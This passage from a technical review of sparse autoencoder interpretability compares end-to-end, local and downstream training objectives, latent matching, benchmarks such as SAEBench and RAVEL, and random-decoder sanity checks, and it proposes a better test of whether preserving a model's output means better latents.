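However, the measure may exaggerate the inconsistency. It gives every token equal weight, including tokens with almost no chance of coming next. It also counts a change that raises all logits equally, even though such a change has no effect on the probabilities. A latent could therefore affect the likely tokens consistently and still score badly. The counts cover only one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent.

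Hoang and colleagues' findings suggest that matching latents by decoder direction alone or activation alone can be misleading, though they don't test matching methods. A latent's decoder direction is the same in every context, but its effect usually varies. Regular activation doesn't guarantee a regular effect either, since the pointer-like latents were chosen for regular activation and their effects still varied. Comparing both direction and activation is much safer within a layer. If two latents in the same layer have the same direction and the same activation on every token, removing either one changes the model in the same way, however complicated the later layers are. This guarantee doesn't hold for latents at different layers, because different computations follow them. Methods that compare effects should do so context by context, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' definition, because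 averaging the effects first could cancel them out.

### Reconstruction and output objectives during training

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) compares objectives directly, though not with SAEs. It splits MLP outputs into components using four older methods, such as singular value decomposition, then holds the components fixed and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each. The objective therefore affects only which components are kept, whereas end-to-end training can also learn new directions.

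Three of the objectives apply to a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. One minimises the error in the activation. The linear objective preserves the predictions of a simple linear map from the activation to the model's output head, and the downstream objective preserves the predictions of the model itself. All three add a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the weights.

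The study covers seven language models, with eight checkpoints and six layers for each. These are the medians:

| Objective | Components kept | Relative KL divergence | Activation error | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.270 | 0.47 |
| Downstream | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.959 | 0.80 |

Relative KL divergence is the KL divergence divided by the model's original loss. An activation error of 1 means the error equals the activation's total variance.

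Each downstream result is paired with a reconstruction result for the same model, checkpoint, layer and decomposition, giving 1,344 pairs. The downstream objective kept a median of 44 percentage points fewer components than reconstruction, with about 2.5 times the KL divergence. It kept 49 points fewer than the linear objective, with about 2.3 times the KL divergence. Reconstruction kept 8 points fewer than the linear objective, with nearly the same KL divergence. In Pythia-410M, the medians correspond to 333 of 513 components kept for reconstruction and 52 for the downstream objective.

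The downstream objective, which minimises KL divergence, ended up with the highest KL divergence, probably because of the shared penalty on keeping components. The reconstruction objective keeps a component that explains 0.2 per cent of the variance, because dropping it adds about 0.002 to the loss and keeping it adds 0.001. The downstream objective drops the same component if doing so changes the KL divergence by only 0.0005. In 93.2 per cent of the pairs, one objective kept fewer components and the other had the lower KL divergence, so neither was better on both measures. Comparing them at the same number of components would show which one selects better ones, and Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one setting of the penalty.

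The small number of components is also less impressive than it looks, because a single MLP only adds to the residual stream and the model can often do without most of what it adds. An activation error of 0.959 means that the downstream selection discarded nearly all the variation in the MLP's output. In ModernCamemBERT, a French model, it kept a median of 0.8 per cent of the components, and in 31 per cent of cases no component had a weight above one half. The predictions still barely changed. Replacing the MLP's whole output with its average would show how far the model's ability to do without that output explains why so few components were needed.

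There is some evidence that the downstream objective keeps components that matter. By a stricter count, it kept about 7 per cent of them, and these accounted for 49 per cent of all the components' total squared influence on the loss, as estimated from gradients. But choosing the same number of components by size alone captured about 3 percentage points more, partly because the estimate grows with a component's size. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that large components with no effect on the output, like $a_1$ in the earlier example, are common in these decompositions.

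With all three objectives, the KL divergence tended to rise at later checkpoints in the Pythia models but fall in EuroBERT-210M. Each model had only one run, so chance could account for some of the differences between models. The 1,344 pairs are repeated measurements on seven models, three of them from the same family, so they aren't independent.

### Benchmarks and random controls

*SAEBench* (2025), the main benchmark for SAEs, gives little help in comparing these training methods, because its published results cover seven types of SAE, none of them end-to-end or jointly trained. Its scores also can't show whether two SAEs have been matched well, because pairing them changes neither one. A test of matched latents would have to check whether both latents in a pair do the same thing.

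Karvonen compared end-to-end SAEs with local ones on these tests, and the end-to-end SAEs did worse on several. The local SAEs also trained on unshuffled text in the same order, so the lack of shuffling could explain the gap only if it hurts end-to-end training more. Alternative routes to the output are also an unlikely explanation, because the end-to-end loss included squared error at the SAE's own layer. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end latents might be more faithful to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests. That is possible, but the scores can't confirm it.

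Removal tests are more favourable to end-to-end SAEs. In the comparison by Kaneko and colleagues, removing the most active latents of an end-to-end SAE changed the output more than removing those of a local SAE. This test measures the size of the effect, but not whether someone could predict it from descriptions of the latents.

Scores like these also need a baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a fixed random decoder, with a fixed random encoder, or with decoder directions that could move but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

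| Measure (type of SAE, L0) | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score (BatchTopK, 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing (BatchTopK, 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK, 160 and above) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at 160 |

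The partly restricted decoder can still learn a great deal, so it is a less strict control than the fully random decoder. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is far above chance, since two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully random decoder did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL.

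But it did just as well on sparse probing. That test picks the best latent for each concept out of 73,728, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many latents, some will fit a concept by chance. A small gain in sparse probing from a new training method is therefore poor evidence that its latents are better.

Another weakness of RAVEL as a test of individual latents is that its mask can select any number of them. To change a city's country, the mask selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 latents in the ReLU SAE that Hoang and colleagues used. A group that large can make a clean edit even if no single latent corresponds to the country.

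Tests on synthetic data avoid this difficulty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8, while a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. When the feature frequencies were more realistic, TopK found 43 per cent and three other types found 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

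*SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstructions. Both results concern squared error, not KL divergence, but they show that an SAE with a better overall score can have worse latents.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic features to test the benchmarks themselves. Its controls include SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect SAE built from the true features, which a sound benchmark should rank first. The shuffled SAE is useful because shuffling leaves every latent's activation unchanged, so a test that uses only activations, such as sparse probing, can't detect the damage.

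There seem to be no published tests of end-to-end, matched or jointly trained SAEs with random parts or on synthetic data of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues say that their method would work for crosscoders but that they haven't tried it. There also seem to be no controls using randomly weighted language models for these methods, although Gerasimov and colleagues ran one for local SAEs. Such a control would be particularly informative for crosscoders. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer even in an untrained model, so a crosscoder may find latents that persist across layers there too. Only persistence beyond that level would be evidence of what the model had learned.

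### Whether better output preservation means better latents

The argument for judging SAEs by how well they preserve the model's output is that latents are supposed to explain what the model does. If two SAEs have equally many active latents and one preserves the output better, it has captured more of what the later layers use. The other has used latents to represent something else, as the local SAE did with the first principal component at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. There seems to be little reason to include a latent that never affects the output in an explanation of that output.

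The main objection to using KL divergence as a test of faithfulness is that it depends on the latents only through their sum, the reconstruction $\hat a$. Separate latents for colours and shapes can give the same sum, and therefore the same KL divergence, as latents for combinations such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty then favours the combinations. A low KL divergence is therefore evidence about the dictionary as a whole, but not about how it divides the information among its latents.

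Squared error also depends only on the sum, so supporters of end-to-end training can reply that this objection is no argument for local training. But squared error constrains the sum more tightly, because only one reconstruction has zero squared error, while many can have zero KL divergence. The downstream variant and Karvonen's mixed loss remove much of this freedom, so the objection is strongest against training on the output alone.

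The low benchmark scores of end-to-end SAEs are further evidence against them, but supporters have a good answer in the random controls. If an SAE with a random decoder can match a fully trained one on sparse probing, such tests are poor measures of latent quality. The benchmarks also test concepts that people chose, which may differ from the model's own units. These objections weaken the case against end-to-end latents but provide no evidence for them. Poor output preservation is therefore stronger evidence against an SAE than good preservation is for its latents.

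A better test would compare local and end-to-end SAEs with the same L0, using several seeds for each. Researchers could predict each latent's effect from half of the contexts in which it is active, then test the prediction in the other half by removing the latent's contribution from the model's original activations. An end-to-end SAE with a random decoder could serve as a control. If it preserved the output almost as well and its latents were just as predictable, the learned directions would explain little of the end-to-end SAEs' performance. Even if end-to-end SAEs did clearly better than local ones, their latents could still represent combinations like "blue square", whose effects are also predictable, so the comparison would also need an interchange test.
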